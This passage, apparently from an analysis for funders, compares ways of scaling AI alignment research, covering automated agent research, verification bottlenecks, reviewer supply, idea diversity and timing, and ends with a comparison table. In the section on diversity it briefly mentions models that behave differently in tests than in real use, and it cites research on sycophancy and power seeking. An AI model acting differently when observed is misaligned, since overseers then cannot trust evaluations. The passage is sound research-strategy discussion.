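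Carlsmith is more hopeful. He accepts that combining evidence into a risk estimate is partly conceptual work, but he doubts that people need major conceptual advances to build the first trustworthy AI systems that do alignment research as well as top experts. He would first automate the research that experiments can check, and use it to test and improve methods of oversight. Those methods would then help people judge the conceptual work. This plan depends on how well methods tested on questions with known answers carry over to questions without known answers, the same uncertainty Bowkis and colleagues identify.

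A funder can test how well a set of results combines by listing the assumptions behind it. For each assumption, an assessor removes every study that relies on it and looks at what remains. If nothing is left, the risk is at least as high as the chance that the assumption is false. Funders could also test the assessors on older models by giving them only the evidence available before a model's release and asking how likely the model was to develop particular faults. Faults they rate at 5% should turn up about one time in twenty.

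### Protection against everyone pursuing the same idea

The example of the ten studies shows why variety can be valuable even when it doesn't improve results. In Anthropic's August experiments, teams that explored a wider range of ideas didn't score higher. But the scores came from tests that people had already designed, and variety mainly protects against mistakes those tests can't detect.

Chen and colleagues pushed agents away from their usual ideas in two extra runs by letting them try a method only if an AI judge considered it new enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Ideas from human researchers scored 36 and 41, respectively. The new methods did at least as well as the usual ones on the main tests. In simulated conversations, however, the new method did much better than the usual one for power seeking but worse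 for sycophancy.

With only two runs, this is mostly evidence that agents can be made to search more widely. A new method also doesn't necessarily protect against the failure of existing ones. Two very different training methods will both fail if they depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as in real use and it doesn't.

People converge on the same ideas too. Resolution believes that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", mostly experimental ones, and that urgent work on current systems tends to draw people in. It gives its research directors independence partly to avoid this, but admits the same could happen there.

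To test a scheme for variety, a funder could ask every project leader for the most likely reason their project would fail, then have an outsider sort the answers into groups. Thirty projects that would fail for the same two reasons offer less protection than five that would fail for five different ones. Counting topics or methods would not show how many projects share a reason for failing.

### Enough research leads and reviewers

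When AI makes research easier to carry out, the people who choose the questions and check the answers become more important. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argued in March that the field's main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. Africa expected AI to help with suggestions, but not to replace human judgement on these points within 18 months. This is only a forecast, and AI has improved quickly since then.

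#### The limit set by checking

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, of which eight go on the research and two on checking it. If AI agents do the eight weeks of research instantly and for free, the project still takes two weeks. Checking is 20% of the original time, so the greatest possible gain is

1 / 0.2 = 5

Agents that work ten times as fast as people would cut the project to 2.8 weeks, a speedup of about 3.6 times. That is already most of the possible speedup, so making the agents even faster adds little unless checking speeds up too. If errors made by AI are harder to find, and checking takes four weeks instead of two, the speedup can't exceed 2.5 times.

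Even a fivefold gain requires enough people who can check the results. If a field of 100 researchers spends a fifth of its total time on checking, that is the equivalent of 20 full-time staff. If all 100 can review reliably, they can leave the research to AI and check five times as many projects. But if only 20 can, and they already review full-time, leaving the research to AI doesn't increase the number of checked results.

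Researchers in other fields are already running into this limit. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes giving groups of agents a topic in optimisation or physical science and no ideas to start from. Within weeks, the agents produced more than the two researchers thought they could fully review in months. The part they had checked contained no major scientific error, so they couldn't dismiss the rest. The paper also cites a survey of scientists in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend over a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

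#### Could cheap research drive reviewers away?

*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) uses an economic model to show how making research easier to produce could reduce the amount of checked knowledge. In the model, a journal editor can't directly see how good a researcher is, but can see how ambitious a paper is. Ambitious work is harder for weaker researchers to produce, so a paper's ambition helps the editor decide whether it deserves close attention. When AI makes ambitious work easier to produce, weaker researchers can more easily imitate stronger ones. Reviewers then spend more of their time on weak papers, feel that reviewing achieves less, and volunteer less often.

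This result depends on quality being hard to observe. If the editor in Achim's model can observe it directly, making research easier to produce harms neither reviewing nor knowledge. So a reliable way to recognise good work will also make it easier for a scheme to keep its reviewers.

The available figures only partly fit the model. The publisher Springer Nature received over 30% more submissions in 2025. On one large submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. However, invitations more than doubled, so the total number of reviews probably held steady. This suggests growing demand on a fixed supply of reviewers rather than a mass departure.

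#### Reducing the work of checking

Machine-checked proofs save reviewers from checking every step, although someone still has to confirm that the theorem means what its authors intended. AI can also look for mistakes. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes how a model that repeatedly criticised its own work found a subtle flaw in an advanced cryptography proof.

*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) proposes that people check only the assumptions an AI researcher adds and the conclusions it reaches, while software handles everything in between. If this reduced checking from 20% of a project to 5%, the maximum gain would rise from fivefold to twentyfold. But in alignment, the assumptions are often the hardest part to judge, so the saving might be much smaller.

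Checking time also varies with the type of research. In Anthropic's April experiment, where the problem had a score, Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. For open-ended work, Kirgis and colleagues found that a careful expert review takes days, which is why they could study only two papers.

A scheme also can't safely assume that AI can take over the checking alone. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 103 teams tried to assess whether research results were reproducible. Teams of people scored 94%, people with AI assistance 91%, and teams led by AI about 37%. Newer agents may do much better, but anyone designing a scheme that relies on them should measure this first.

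A simple test is to compare the number of results a scheme produces each month with the number competent outsiders check. If it produces 50 and outsiders check 10, 480 will be unchecked after a year. To judge whether a scheme has enough research leads, a funder can ask how many people in it could take over a team if the team's leader left.

### Results before the systems they concern

Safety research is much less useful if it arrives after people have begun to rely on the system it studies. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than AI's other abilities, which are easier to measure. Their teams of five agents could try about 150 methods in two days only because each trial was short, but some faults may appear only when a model works on a task for days.

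If each trial took three days, the same five agents would need 90 days for 150 trials. With 150 agents, all the trials could run at once and finish in three days, but no agent could learn from another's results. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which methods will work, so that researchers run long experiments only on the most promising ones.

New kinds of fault cause a further delay, because agents can't improve a score until somebody has written a test. To speed this up, Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a new fault into a realistic test. They also suggest using the faults of earlier models to predict those of the next one, so that people could prepare tests in advance.

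A scheme can also meet this requirement if AI development slows down. Carlsmith thinks slowing development would remain extremely important even if people succeeded in automating alignment research. He considers rushing through that research while AI is rapidly improving itself very dangerous.

A scheme's leaders should state in advance which generation of models each result is for and when it has to be ready, allowing time for checking and for companies to adopt it. A funder can later test whether the scheme is fast enough by comparing those dates with the models' actual release dates. If useful results keep arriving one generation late, producing more of them won't solve the problem.

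### How four kinds of scheme compare

The table scores mentoring programmes such as MATS, divided problem lists such as the Alignment Project's, automated benchmark research such as Anthropic's, and theory with automation, as Resolution plans it. The scores are judgements based on what is known about these cases, and other schemes of the same kind could do better or worse. A scheme with a low score may still be worth funding, because it can supply what another lacks. Mentoring, for example, trains people who could later review the work of AI agents.

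| Requirement | Mentoring programmes | Divided problem lists | Automated benchmark research | Theory with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems that people can divide | Fair: mentors can split off short projects, but long questions don't fit into 12 weeks | Good: specialists in many fields can start at the same time | Good: agents can test many methods side by side | Fair: agents can share precise conjectures, but people must first find the right definitions |
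| Telling real progress from apparent progress | Fair: mentors follow the work closely but have no firm test for conceptual projects | Fair: specialists can check a result more easily than its relevance to alignment | Fair: hidden tests expose many false gains, but only for faults that people can measure | Fair: proofs and experiments catch different errors, but a bad definition can pass both |
| Combining results into one judgement | Poor: fellows write separate papers that nobody has to combine | Poor: more than 60 projects use different methods, with no clear plan for joining them | Poor: scores on ten faults don't give the probability that a model is safe | Fair: linking different theories is a central aim, but there is no joint result yet |
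| Protection against everyone pursuing the same idea | Fair: mentors offer many directions, but short projects favour quick results | Good: different disciplines bring different assumptions | Poor: copies of one model tend to settle on the same technique | Fair: directors choose their own approaches, but their agents may share the same errors |
| Enough research leads and reviewers | Fair: it trains future leads, but slowly | Fair: it attracts experienced outsiders but depends on a few people to write the problems | Good: a computer does most of the scoring, though people must design the tests | Poor: it needs the scarcest people and may take them from other groups |
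| Results before the systems they concern | Poor: a newcomer usually needs years to become a lead | Fair: single projects may finish in a year or two, but combining them will take longer | Good: it can reduce a known fault within days, though faults in long tasks will take more time | Poor: its founders aren't confident that automation will work in time |
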